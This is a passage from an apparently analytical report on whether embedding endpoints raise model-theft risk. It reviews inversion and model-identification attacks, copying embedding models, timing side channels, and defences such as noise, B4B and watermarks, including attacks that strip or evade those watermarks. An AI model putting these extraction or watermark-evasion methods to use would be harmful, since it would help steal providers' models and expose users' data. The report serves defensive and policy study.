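Jha and colleagues present vec2vec as a threat to privacy, since translated vectors revealed information such as the topic of an email. It could also help with theft, because the software learns to translate in both directions. An attacker could embed a new text with the known model and translate the result into the unknown model's space, imitating that model without ever querying it. Jha and colleagues don't describe this use, and most copyists wouldn't need it. Anyone who can buy vectors from an endpoint already has the matching texts, and training on those pairs is simpler. Translation would make sense for someone who had stolen a database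 of vectors and had no access to the model that made them.

One of the baselines, which compared vectors without translating them, is more relevant to ordinary copying. Three of the models, E5, GTE and Stella, started from BERT, and in this baseline their vectors for the same text matched at least 99% of the time. This supports Tamber and colleagues' suspicion that a shared origin in BERT made Cohere's model easier to copy.

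### Whose secrets are at risk?

The victim of an inversion attack is usually the owner of the text, such as a hospital whose patient notes are stored in a vector database. The attack doesn't reveal the embedding model's weights or architecture, though the company that sells the model may lose customers if they stop trusting embeddings.

The provider is the victim when the embedded text is its own. For example, if an outsider obtained the vector of a confidential system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before a user's messages to a chatbot, inversion might recover some of those instructions. A competitor could use them to imitate the product's behaviour, but not to reconstruct the model's weights. Vectors of unpublished training examples could be more useful, since the recovered text might help train a rival model.

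None of the inversion experiments described above tested vectors of system prompts. Their results suggest that long prompts would be hard to recover exactly, since success fell sharply between 32 and 81 tokens. Recovery would also be harder if the endpoint added a hidden prompt to every text before embedding it, because Vec2Text has to compare the stolen vector with the vector of each guess alone, and the endpoint would add the hidden prompt to the guesses too.

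*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* cites a 2024 study that reconstructed prompts from the next-token probabilities of models including Llama-2. If a provider already sells complete log-probabilities, also selling embeddings of the same prompts might therefore add little risk.

### Identifying a model from its search results

Raelijohn and colleagues published the embedding inference attack in July 2026. It identifies which embedding model a search system uses from the documents the system returns, without needing their order or scores. The attacker also needs the same document collection and a list of candidate models that includes the right one.

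The attacker sends the system a question, runs the same question through each candidate model and compares the sets of documents using the Jaccard index:

J = documents in both sets / documents in either set

Suppose the system returns documents A, B and C, and a candidate model returns A, B and D. Two documents appear in both sets and four appear in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.5. The attacker rules out every candidate that scores below 1 and asks new questions until one model is left.

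Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open embedding models and counted how many questions could each identify the right model alone. They don't give an accuracy rate. With three documents returned per question, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically generated questions (17%) could identify the model. With five documents, 4,547 (61%) could. All 33 of their handmade inputs worked, including strings of random letters and instructions such as "Short answer only". An attacker can also combine weaker questions, and a few were enough on average.

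The researchers did not test the attack on proprietary models, or in cases where the attacker splits long documents differently than the target does. Many search systems also use a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results. The attack still ruled out the wrong models when a reranker was used, but a reranker could also change the right model's results, and an attacker who applied the rule strictly would then discard the right model.

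Search systems can make the attack harder by returning only documents above a minimum similarity. A threshold of 0.6 cut successful generated questions from 1,249 to 194 and stopped all the handmade ones. It hardly affected search with some models but ruined it with another, LaBSE.

Withholding vectors therefore doesn't by itself hide which model a system uses. This matters for privacy, because methods such as Vec2Text require the attacker to know the embedding model. It matters less for theft, because knowing a model's name doesn't give the attacker a copy. If the model is open, the attacker can download it legally. If a company sells the model's vectors elsewhere, the attacker learns where to buy vectors to make a copy. A private model that isn't on any public list would stay unidentified.

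### Why a privacy result can't settle a question about theft

How easily someone can recover text from a model's vectors is separate from how easily they can copy the model. If an endpoint returned the letters of each text as numbers, anyone could recover the text, but there would be no model worth stealing. Someone could also copy a model that returns one score for how positive a film review is, even though nobody could reconstruct the review from that score.

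Real embeddings lie between these extremes, and a defence can affect the two risks differently. When Morris and colleagues added slight noise to GTR-base's vectors, the reconstruction score fell by 87% but search quality fell by only 2%. Someone could probably still use the noisy vectors to train a good copy, since they work almost as well for search.

Another difference is that inverting vectors requires access to someone else's vectors, while someone copying the model can work entirely from public texts and an ordinary API account. Database owners can therefore reduce the risk of inversion by controlling who can read their databases, but this would not hinder copying.

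To judge the risk of model theft when deciding who may use its embedding endpoint, a provider therefore needs evidence from copying experiments. The 92% recovery rate doesn't show that customers can steal the model. Closing the endpoint would hinder Vec2Text by stopping new queries, but an attacker who already held stolen vectors and 1,000 matching texts could still use ALGEN.

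## How well do limits and watermarks on embedding endpoints work?

A provider can try to stop customers from copying its embedding model, or watermark the vectors so that it can later prove that someone did. The best preventive defence tested so far cut a copy's accuracy on one task from 65% to 36% and barely affected honest customers, but its inventors tested it only on image encoders. Watermarks don't make a copy worse, but they often let the owner recognise it. However, several watermarking schemes that passed their inventors' tests failed in later ones.

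### Volume limits and account checks

The simplest defence is to limit how many vectors each customer can buy, but copying a model doesn't take many. At roughly 78 tokens each, the 8.7 million passages that Tamber and colleagues used would cost about $88 to embed at OpenAI's price. Spread over a month, that is about three passages per second. A company that indexes ten million documents of 200 tokens each sends about three times as many tokens, so someone copying the model would look like a medium-sized customer.

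A much lower limit would make the copies worse, although 100,000 vectors were enough for a fairly good copy of Cohere's model. A limit of 100,000 per account would also shut out a company with ten million documents, and a copyist could still get the full set of vectors through 87 accounts. Identity and payment checks make each extra account more expensive, but 87 is few compared with the about 24,000 accounts used in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

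Monitoring is also harder for embeddings than for narrower services. Liu and colleagues point out that an encoder is meant to accept inputs for all kinds of tasks, which makes an abnormal query hard to define. When providers responded to the 2024 attack on log-probabilities, they could restrict a few options and leave the text output alone. An embedding endpoint has no such option because the vector is the output customers need.

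### Making every vector less informative

A provider can also give every customer a less exact vector by cutting it short, rounding its numbers, adding random noise or multiplying it by a secret matrix.

Shortening the vectors an endpoint returns does little to prevent copying unless the cut is severe, and a cut that severe would also ruin the vectors for honest customers. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested shortening as something a copyist might do, in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*. They kept only the first 1,024 of the 1,536 numbers in vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, and classification accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point on four datasets. If a provider made the same cut, honest customers would hardly notice, and a copyist would still get nearly everything.

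Liu and colleagues tested three defences: rounding the numbers in each vector, setting all but the largest to zero, and making small changes designed to mislead the copy's training. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such changes lowered a copy's accuracy from 78% to 42% in one of those tests. Liu and colleagues still judged all three defences insufficient. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) reports that perturbing or truncating the vectors also substantially harms legitimate users.

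Random noise has a more basic weakness. Suppose the true vector is t, the provider adds noise ε that averages zero, and the copy returns s. The copy's expected squared error is then

E‖s − (t + ε)‖² = ‖s − t‖² + E‖ε‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the copy, so training still pushes s towards t. Someone copying the model needs more examples, but the noise averages out over millions of them. An honest customer comparing two documents has only one noisy vector for each, so they can't average out the noise.

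In experiments with fewer queries, noise hurt honest users and copyists about equally. When Dubiński and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every vector, each group lost less than 1%. With a standard deviation of 10, both lost between 15% and more than 40%. A copyist who expects a defence can do better. Ren and colleagues raised the accuracy of copies made from altered vectors by up to 24.63%.

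A secret projection hides the model's true coordinates but doesn't prevent functional copying, because the student model learns to produce the projected vectors. For example, a watermarking scheme called WET transforms every vector with a secret matrix. In Chen and colleagues' test, the transformed vectors had an average cosine similarity near zero with the originals, yet classification accuracy fell by at most about half a point. The copies learned the transformed vectors so well that the owner could recognise the copies by the transformation.

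### Noise that grows with a customer's coverage

Dubiński and colleagues designed B4B, a defence meant to add noise only where it would hurt copyists. It relies on the observation that an honest customer usually has one kind of data, whose vectors occupy a small part of the vector space, while a copyist needs vectors from all over the space.

B4B divides the space into 4,096 regions, which the researchers call buckets, and records the share c of them that each customer's vectors have reached. It then adds noise with the standard deviation

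σ = λ · (exp(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1)

The researchers set λ to 0.000001, α to 1 and β to 0.8. With these settings, a customer who has reached 30% of the buckets gets noise of about 0.0002, which is harmless. At 80%, the noise is 1, and noise of about 0.5 was already enough to reduce accuracy on the test tasks to random guessing. Ordinary image collections reached less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries, while about 100,000 varied images from ImageNet reached 80%.

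B4B also transforms each account's vectors differently, for example by shuffling the numbers, to discourage copyists from spreading queries over several accounts. A copyist who does so must send some of the same images through two accounts to learn how one set of vectors maps onto the other. The table gives accuracy at sorting photographs into ten categories, where guessing would get 10%.

| Who queries the encoder | Without B4B | With B4B |
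|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Copyist, 50,000 queries, one account | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Copyist, 100,000 queries, one account | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Copyist, 100,000 queries, two accounts | not tested | 39.6% |
| Copyist, 100,000 queries, six accounts | not tested | 26.6% |

The effect was smaller on an easier task, recognising items of clothing, where the copy made with 50,000 queries fell from 88.5% to 70.0%.

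These are the best results for any preventive defence discussed here, but they may not carry over to a commercial text endpoint. The honest customers in the experiment had narrow collections, such as pictures of house numbers. A company that indexes news or general web pages would cover much of the embedding space, just as someone copying the model does, so it would get the same noise.

The tests with several accounts also fixed the total number of queries. Each account used 10,000 queries to learn the mapping, so ten accounts sharing 100,000 queries had none left for training. A real attacker could buy more queries, since 10,000 more passages of 78 tokens cost about ten cents at OpenAI's text price.

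The transformations could also harm text customers more than the table suggests. Dubiński and colleagues measured the loss with linear classifiers, which can adapt when the coordinates change. Search systems compare the angles between vectors, which some of the transformations alter. The provider could use only rotations and shuffles, which preserve angles, but two customers still could not combine their vectors, and a shared collection such as the one Cohere published for researchers would be useless to anyone with a different account.

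### How a watermark gets into a copy

A watermark in an embedding is a small, secret change to some of the vectors, which a model trained on them learns to reproduce. Peng and colleagues introduced the first scheme for text embeddings, EmbMarker, in 2023. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS*, explain how it works. The provider picks a set of moderately common words as triggers and keeps one vector, the target, secret. When a customer's text contains triggers, the endpoint mixes a little of the target into the answer:

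e′ = Norm((1 − u) · e + u · t)

Here e is the true embedding, t is the target, and Norm scales the result to length 1. The weight u grows with the number of trigger words. Suppose e is (1, 0), t is (0, 1) and u is 0.2. The customer receives (0.97, 0.24), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true embedding and 0.24 to the target, up from 0.

A copyist who trains on such vectors teaches the student that trigger words move a text towards the target. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it some texts full of trigger words and some without any, and compares the two groups:

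Δ = average cos(trigger texts, t) − average cos(plain texts, t)

Δ should be close to zero for a model trained on unmarked vectors. The owner also calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups came from the same distribution. In most of the research, a p-value below 0.05 counts as proof of copying.

That standard is lenient for an accusation of theft, since one in twenty models that weren't copied would fail the test by chance. In practice, copies trained on marked vectors often have far smaller p-values. When Wang and colleagues trained a BERT model to copy text-embedding-ada-002 from vectors marked with EmbMarker, Δ was 0.097 and the p-value was below 10⁻¹¹.

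### Attacks on watermarks, and the replies

EmbMarker moves every marked vector towards the same target, which gives the vectors a shared component. In 2024, Shetty and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this component to remove the mark. Their scheme, WARDEN, uses several targets. Wang and colleagues responded with ESpeW, which replaces only the values closest to zero in each vector with the target's values at those positions. The positions differ from one vector to the next, so the marked vectors share no single component.

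Four teams, including Wang's and Chen's, have since tested WARDEN and ESpeW against this kind of attack. The other two teams' results are in *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues). All four teams used vectors from text-embedding-ada-002 and a BERT student. The table shows the p-values after the attack for a dataset of film reviews. The owner wants a value below 0.05.

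| Tested by | WARDEN | ESpeW |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | above 0.08 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
| Li and colleagues | below 10⁻⁴ | above 0.34 |
| Yang and colleagues | below 0.02 | below 10⁻¹¹ |
| Chen and colleagues | below 10⁻⁴ | below 10⁻⁹ |

The results for both watermarking schemes conflict. Differences in settings may explain some of the conflict, but a provider could not tell from these results whether either watermark would hold up in a dispute.

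A copyist can also dilute trigger words by using software to reword the texts. WET avoids triggers by transforming every vector, but its test depends on the vectors keeping their original layout. Chen and colleagues compared the schemes on four datasets. The table shows the number of datasets on which the owner could still recognise the copy.

| Scheme | No attack | Attack on shared component | Reworded texts | Changed vector layout |
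|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARDEN | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ESpeW | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| WET | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GeoMark | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

GeoMark, Chen and colleagues' own scheme, marks vectors based on a text's meaning rather than its words, as other recent schemes do. The provider picks five points in the vector space, all far from the secret target, and marks any vector that lands near one of them. Rewording a text usually leaves its vector near the same point, so the mark survives.

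RegionMarker divides a simplified version of the embedding space into 16 regions and marks about a fifth of them, each with its own target. It passed every test Yang and colleagues report on two datasets, though only narrowly in one case. Li and colleagues' scheme, SemMark, uses a small neural network to give each text in the marked regions its own mark. It passed all their tests on four datasets.

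Watermarks based on meaning can falsely flag models that copied nothing, because texts in one region may already lie closer to the target than other texts do. When Chen and colleagues applied their reconstruction of RegionMarker to vectors without any watermark, it wrongly detected copying on three of four datasets, twice with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. They had no official software and were promoting a rival scheme, but Li and colleagues found the same problem in a simplified version of their own method, which used one fixed mark and wrongly detected copying on all four datasets. The full versions of SemMark and GeoMark did not flag the unmarked models.

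### What watermarks cost honest customers

Most of the watermarks barely affect classification. When Chen and colleagues tested the four schemes without an attack, none lowered accuracy by more than about half a point. The watermarks also add little delay, with GeoMark taking 0.017 milliseconds per query and SemMark about half a millisecond.

Estimates of how much the vectors change are less consistent. Wang and colleagues put the change from ESpeW at less than 1%, measured by cosine similarity, while Chen and colleagues found about 3%, and Li and colleagues 7% to 8%. GeoMark's vectors are about 98% similar to the originals on average, but if that average covers all vectors and a fifth of them carry the mark, the marked ones are only about 90% similar.

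None of these four teams' main tests measured search performance. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative can tolerate small shifts in the vectors. But in a search system, moving the vectors of marked documents towards one target also moves them closer to each other, which could change the documents' ranking. A provider would have to test this before marking the vectors it sells.

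### When proof is possible

To test a suspect model, the owner needs that model's vectors, so the test works against a competitor who sells a copy through a public endpoint but not against a company that uses its copy only in private.

Even someone who sells a copied model publicly can interfere with the owner's watermark test. Li and colleagues trained a detector to recognise the owner's test queries and had the suspect service answer them with unrelated vectors. This defeated EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW on all four datasets, because their test texts are packed with trigger words and look odd. WET and SemMark, which test with ordinary texts, still worked. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) lists stealthiness among the properties a watermark needs, along with carrying over from the vectors to the copied model and not flagging innocent models.

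Some methods look for evidence of copying without marking the vectors. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* compares a suspect model's vectors for the owner's private training data with its vectors for new data. Copies inherit a slight difference between the two sets that independently trained models lack. The difference is hard to measure because encoders overfit their training data less than classifiers do. Researchers are also working on fingerprints, which identify a model from its normal behaviour. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) aims to recognise a copy after someone has rotated, rescaled or shifted its vectors. Neither method would reduce accuracy for customers.

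Proof of copying is useful mainly for enforcing contracts. A provider can forbid customers to train competing models on its vectors, which gives it grounds to close an account or sue. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI lets customers share their embeddings online, and someone who downloads them may never have accepted OpenAI's terms. Someone who copies a model through false accounts or from another jurisdiction may also be hard to sue. Contract terms probably deter established companies most, because they have reputations and assets to lose.

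### The risk that remains

Few of these defences have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked, though Dubiński and colleagues tested B4B against attackers who responded by opening more accounts, and Ren and colleagues designed their attack around known kinds of perturbation. SemMark, RegionMarker and GeoMark were mostly tested against attacks that target weaknesses in earlier schemes. EmbMarker looked reliable until someone designed an attack for it, so the newest results show only that these schemes fix known problems.

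None of the experiments described above tested a defence on a live service with paying customers. The watermark researchers bought or collected OpenAI's vectors and added the marks themselves, while the B4B experiments used public image encoders. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies on language-model services more generally, including 50 of defences, and found that researchers tested defences on production services at less than half the rate of attacks.

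When a provider decides who may use an endpoint, the relevant risk is what a copyist could still do despite the provider's defences. Even a perfectly enforced limit of 100,000 vectors would have allowed a copyist to make a usable copy of Cohere's model. A watermark does not make the copy worse, so it reduces the risk only if fear of being caught deters the copyist or the provider can recover its losses afterwards.

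Comparing the risk of embedding endpoints with that of other API access also requires comparing their defences. A provider may monitor its chatbot closely for distillation and its embedding endpoint barely at all, or the reverse. Comparing defended text access with undefended embeddings would make the endpoint look riskier than it needs to be, because the provider could apply the same account checks to both.

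## How do existing access frameworks classify embeddings, and on what evidence?

Frameworks for access to AI models classify embeddings in conflicting ways, largely because they use the word for different things. Two frameworks put embeddings among a model's internals, a third treats them as an ordinary output, and a fourth doesn't list them. None supports its warnings about theft with an experiment in which someone stole a text-generating model through an embedding endpoint. The closest evidence they cite is the 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues, which used log-probabilities.

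### Why access comes in tiers

Outside evaluators who check whether a new model has dangerous abilities can often only send prompts and read the answers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this access is too limited for a confident result. Nobody can try every prompt, so evaluators who find nothing dangerous may have used the wrong ones. Fine-tuning the model or examining its hidden states may reveal abilities that prompting missed.

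Limited access to models can also constrain safety research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. In 32 of the papers, the researchers or their organisation had built the model they studied, and only six relied on an API alone. Seven interviewees, all based at universities, said the access they could get often decided which projects they took on.

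Providers hesitate to offer deeper access because it shows outsiders more of the model. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who work for several companies could accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

The usual compromise is to grant access in tiers. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving shallow access to many researchers and reserving the more sensitive kinds for people who have earned trust, for instance by signing a confidentiality agreement. They build on Shevlane's idea of structured access, which was meant from the start to prevent users both from doing harm with a model and from reproducing it. If a framework puts embeddings in a more restricted tier, a provider may therefore take that as a warning that they make a model easier to copy.

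*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes levels of access that later frameworks have adopted. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to them. Charnock and colleagues combine these levels with rules about which documents an evaluator receives and call the resulting levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

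Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use the same three levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, mostly through workshops, and Google supported the project. Their main product is a table, the Access–Risk Matrix, that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk, including model theft.

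### Where the frameworks put embeddings

| Framework | Where embeddings sit | What the word means there | Theft risk claimed | Research cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucknall and Trager | Inspecting internals | Vectors inside a transformer at a chosen layer | Full access to activations reveals approximate weights | None |
| Charnock and colleagues, following Casper and colleagues | Grey-box access | Vectors for the input tokens inside the model | Grey-box access can reveal the width and size, and white-box access "embedding layers" or weights | Carlini and colleagues for width, size and "embedding layers"; Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues for weights |
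| Hurel and colleagues | Not listed | Not defined | Medium for outputs, high for reading internals | Carlini and colleagues, among others, for outputs; research on securing weights for internals |
| Zhou and colleagues | Optional output for any customer | The vector an API returns | None from embeddings | Only privacy studies |

Bucknall and Trager's category "embeddings and residual stream" covers hidden states, since the residual stream is the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They clearly did not mean embedding endpoints, because their appendix on what commercial APIs offered in August 2023 lists the category as unavailable from both OpenAI and Google, and both companies sold embeddings at the time.

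The appendix's reasons are that OpenAI's feature embeds the customer's text without generating any output, and that Google's embeddings come from a separate model that doesn't show the intermediate vectors of any other. Citing this framework to justify restricting an embedding endpoint therefore means relying on the heading and ignoring the notes. Bucknall and Trager don't say where an endpoint belongs, but the nearest fit is probably their category of basic sampling, in which a user sends an input and receives the model's output.

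Charnock and colleagues list "input embeddings" together with neuron activations, the numbers that individual units inside the model produce. In the strict sense, a token's input embedding is its row in the input embedding table, so access to input embeddings would directly expose part of the model. An evaluator could record the whole table by sending every token in the vocabulary once. For the smallest LLaMA model, that would take 32,000 tokens and yield 131 million exact weights, with no unknown matrix G to resolve. In a model like GPT-2, which uses the same table for input and output, the evaluator would also have the output projection matrix.

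Input embeddings in this sense belong in a restricted tier. An embedding endpoint doesn't give access to them, because even a one-token text passes through every layer before the endpoint returns a vector.

Zhou and colleagues use "embedding" to mean the vector an API returns. They group attackers by who they are and what they can access. Their least privileged customer can send queries and receive text, "optionally log-probabilities or embeddings", so a customer who buys embeddings falls into the same class as one who uses a chatbot.

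A provider using the Access–Risk Matrix to rate an embedding endpoint would have to decide which row applies. Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from "Query and Inference" as medium, and that row includes logits as well as text. They rate read access to "Model Internals" as high because someone could copy the weights directly or steal the architectural blueprint, but this row combines activations with the weights and the architecture. Anyone who can read the weights doesn't need activations to steal a model, so the high rating is weak evidence about activations alone and even weaker evidence about a pooled vector.

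Hurel and colleagues' definitions of risk are more useful than the rows of their matrix. They rate a risk as high if the access is a primary mechanism of the attack and the attack would be much harder without it, and as low if the access contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. By these definitions, an embedding endpoint poses a high risk to the embedding model behind it, because anyone copying that model gets nearly all their training data from the endpoint. The same endpoint probably poses a low risk to the provider's chatbot if the vectors come from a retrained model. The low rating is the relevant one here because the matrix covers closed frontier models, which are typically large language models. Hurel and colleagues call all their ratings indicative and expect them to change with context.

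The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't settle the matter either. It sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, including giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues both note that the Code doesn't define what "appropriate" means in practice. According to Hurel and colleagues, appropriate access can include internal components of the model under evaluation. That would presumably cover a chatbot's hidden states, but an embedding endpoint that runs a different model isn't one of the chatbot's components.

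The Code recognises "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these to their three access levels, with grey-box access as the state of the art. They think this level might suit models with large jumps in capability. If regulators agreed, evaluators of such models could reasonably ask to see input embeddings. This would not affect what ordinary customers can buy.

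### A log-probability attack cited for embeddings

The most misleading evidence is in Charnock and colleagues' discussion of white-box access. They write that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer a model. (Gradients measure how a small change to a weight or an input would change the model's error or output.) They add that evaluators might recover internal parameters, "embedding layers" or even weights, and cite Carlini and colleagues for the embedding layers.

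In that attack, Carlini and colleagues recovered the output projection matrix from log-probabilities, using the logit bias option. They used neither activations nor gradients. Elsewhere in their paper, Charnock and colleagues describe the attack correctly, saying that an evaluator could analyse log-probabilities to find a model's size and width. The wording of their incorrect description probably comes from Carlini and colleagues, who call the matrix the "embedding projection layer".

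This slip could easily mislead a reader who is deciding what to do about an embedding endpoint, because "embedding" refers to three different things. The "input embeddings" in the table of sensitive access are vectors for tokens, the "embedding layers" that researchers have stolen from commercial models are matrices, and the endpoint returns vectors for whole texts. A reader who confuses them may conclude that access to embeddings made the theft possible. A provider that closed its embedding endpoint for this reason, but still offered log-probabilities and logit bias, would not have stopped any part of the attack.

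The other two citations don't show that embedding endpoints are dangerous either. For internal parameters, Charnock and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Milli and colleagues about gradients, which embedding endpoints don't return. For weights, they cite Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, whose attack recovered only a classifier's last layer, without access to the target's activations.

Charnock and colleagues are still right that activations help an attacker. Each weight matrix in a transformer turns one vector into another. An attacker who sees both vectors for enough tokens can solve for the matrix by least squares, just as for the last layer. The attacker would need about 4,096 tokens, with sufficiently varied input vectors, to recover a matrix that takes 4,096 numbers as input in the smallest LLaMA model. The attacker could recover most of the model by repeating this for every matrix.

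Bucknall and Trager say, without giving a source, that someone with "comprehensive access to activations" could infer a model's weights approximately and "without significant difficulty". The claim is plausible if "comprehensive" means the numbers that enter and leave every matrix. It doesn't apply to an endpoint that returns one vector from the end of a different model.

### Depth is an imperfect guide to theft

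The log-probability attack also shows that shallow access can leak more than people expect. In October 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended that providers let researchers see logits. They left out activations and weights, partly because they considered them too sensitive. Their appendix lists logit bias and log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens among the features OpenAI already sold. A few months later, Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could combine these two features to recover a matrix from the model.

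Response times can also leak information about a model. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit by Gu and colleagues, who tested 17 commercial API providers in the second half of 2024 and found that eight cached prompts. These providers save their calculations for the beginning of a text and reuse them when another request begins the same way, so the second response arrives faster. From these differences in response time, Gu and colleagues inferred that one of OpenAI's embedding models is decoder-only, the design used in GPT models.

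The inference works because the provider can reuse the hidden states for the opening words only if later words don't change them, which is true only of a model that reads from left to right.

The audit used an embedding endpoint's response times, not its vectors, to find an architectural fact that OpenAI's guide doesn't give. To prevent this leak, a provider would have to stop caching or hide the time it saves, for instance by delaying the faster answers. Adding noise to the vectors or shortening them wouldn't help. Separate caches for each customer wouldn't be enough either, because a customer could time two of its own texts that begin the same way and end differently.

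Zhou and colleagues list 25 classes of attack on language-model services and the access each one needs. Only one, embedding inversion, needs embeddings. They classify it as a threat to user data and assume the attacker is a company that holds other people's embeddings, not a customer who buys its own. The attacks they list against the model itself use text, log-probabilities or timing.

This is weak evidence that embeddings are safe, because the list omits copying an embedding model from its vectors, which Tamber and colleagues did with products from OpenAI and Cohere. But it does suggest that researchers who study attacks on language-model services have not seen embeddings as an important way to steal a generative model.

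### How much does intermediate access add?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel et al., 2025) treats it as an open question how much intermediate access worsens the vulnerabilities a model already has under black-box access. This question concerns the marginal risk of the whole grey-box tier.

The 2026 frameworks don't answer this question. Charnock and colleagues say that theft risk rises with depth of access, but they don't measure the increase. Experts on Hurel and colleagues' taskforce told them that researchers have barely studied many types of data for the threats they might enable. Hurel and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which risks are still theoretical, and they want evaluators and developers to collect real-world evidence and use it to correct the ratings.

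Charnock and colleagues' grey-box tier may not have a single level of model-theft risk, because it covers such different kinds of access: choosing how the model samples its next token, seeing log-probabilities, fine-tuning on custom data and observing neuron activations. An evaluator who reads the input embedding table learns millions of the model's weights, while one who changes the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more or less random, learns very little about them. Evidence about log-probabilities therefore doesn't apply to embeddings merely because both count as grey-box access.

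A tier that grants both final hidden states and logits carries more risk than the two permissions would suggest separately, because an attacker can combine these outputs to recover the output projection matrix exactly. Hurel and colleagues similarly warn that attackers can use seemingly low-risk access as a step towards something more serious.

### Precaution or ordinary access?

The case for precaution starts from the history of log-probabilities, which OpenAI sold as a routine feature and providers restricted only after researchers had worked out an attack. Someone could find a comparable weakness in embeddings. By then, customers would already hold billions of vectors, which a provider couldn't recover by closing the endpoint.

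This case is stronger because outsiders often don't know which model produced an endpoint's vectors, or how much training changed that model from its parent. Without this information, researchers can't easily test whether the vectors leak information about the parent, so the lack of a published attack is less reassuring than it would be for a well-understood system. Ordinary customers would also lose little if providers withheld raw hidden states, since they mostly want one good vector per text.

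The argument for leaving embeddings in the ordinary tier is that the vectors are what customers use the endpoint to get. If a provider restricted them, companies that rely on embeddings for search would lose the service or have to apply for access.

Access tiers for evaluators also can't protect embeddings that the public can buy. If a provider made vetted evaluators sign an agreement to receive the same vectors it sells for a few cents, a thief would open a customer account instead. The agreement would take up staff time, which Charnock and colleagues say companies may already lack for the safeguards that deeper access requires. That time would be better spent on log-probabilities, for which there is evidence of a leak, or on distillation from text, which companies report on a large scale.

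Copying the embedding model is still a real risk, but it doesn't justify treating the endpoint like access to a frontier model's internals, because the embedding product costs at most $0.20 per million text tokens and competes with good free models. A provider can weigh the potential loss against its sales, as it would for any other product that competitors can imitate.

The case for ordinary access is stronger for endpoints that run a separate, retrained model. The comparison with log-probabilities is weak there, because the log-probabilities came from the model that attackers wanted to steal, and a single matrix mapped its hidden states to its logits. An attacker starting from a retrained model's embeddings would have to reverse the projection, the pooling and the retraining to recover the parent model's weights. None of the frameworks describes a way to do this.

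Precaution makes much more sense for an endpoint that returns a generative model's hidden states, even if the provider calls them embeddings. Such an endpoint belongs in a restricted tier, alongside activations. Bucknall and Trager made nearly the same distinction in 2023 between the vectors inside a model and the embeddings that OpenAI and Google sold.

Some products fall close to that line, such as OpenAI's 2022 endpoint, which returned the last hidden state of a retrained GPT model. A provider can classify such a product because it knows which weights it started from, how it retrained them and what it did to the vectors before returning them. If it doesn't publish these details, which OpenAI's current guide omits, customers and outside evaluators have to trust its classification.

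## What evidence would justify treating embeddings as a separate risk?

Treating embeddings as a separate risk would be justified if spending money on them let an attacker make a clearly better copy of a generative model than spending the same amount on text and log-probabilities. None of the studies discussed so far measured this, but researchers could do so with an open model. Until they do, a provider can still choose a sensible tier for most endpoints, because the choice also depends on how much a restriction would hinder honest users.

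### A formula for marginal risk

Let Q(S, B) be the quality of the best copy an attacker can make with a set of outputs S and a budget B. If e stands for embeddings, their marginal risk is

M(S, B) = Q(S + e, B) − Q(S, B)

Quality can mean a test score, agreement with the victim (the model under attack) or the number of weights recovered. Each measure gives its own M, and embeddings could raise one M without affecting the others.

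The word "best" covers every method open to the attacker, including ignoring the embeddings, so M can't be negative. Researchers can test only some methods, so a measured M can be too low or far too high. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example with logits instead of embeddings. A small Qwen model learned to imitate a larger one on competition mathematics. The small model scored 15.6 before training, and the larger one scored 56.5.

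| Training method | What the student gets from the teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Text | 17.3 |
| ExOPD | Logits | 35.3 |
| ROPD | Text | 45.9 |

ROPD, using text alone, beat both of the first two methods, so the 18-point gap between those two doesn't measure how much logits add. Measuring that would require testing the best method for an attacker who has both text and logits.

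M also depends on S. Suppose a copy made from text scores 64, and adding embeddings raises it to 66, while a copy made from text and log-probabilities scores 70 with or without embeddings. M is 2 for the first attacker and 0 for the second. Other access can also increase M, since raw hidden states are more dangerous if the attacker also has log-probabilities. A risk rating for embeddings therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker's other access.

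### Why budgets should be in money

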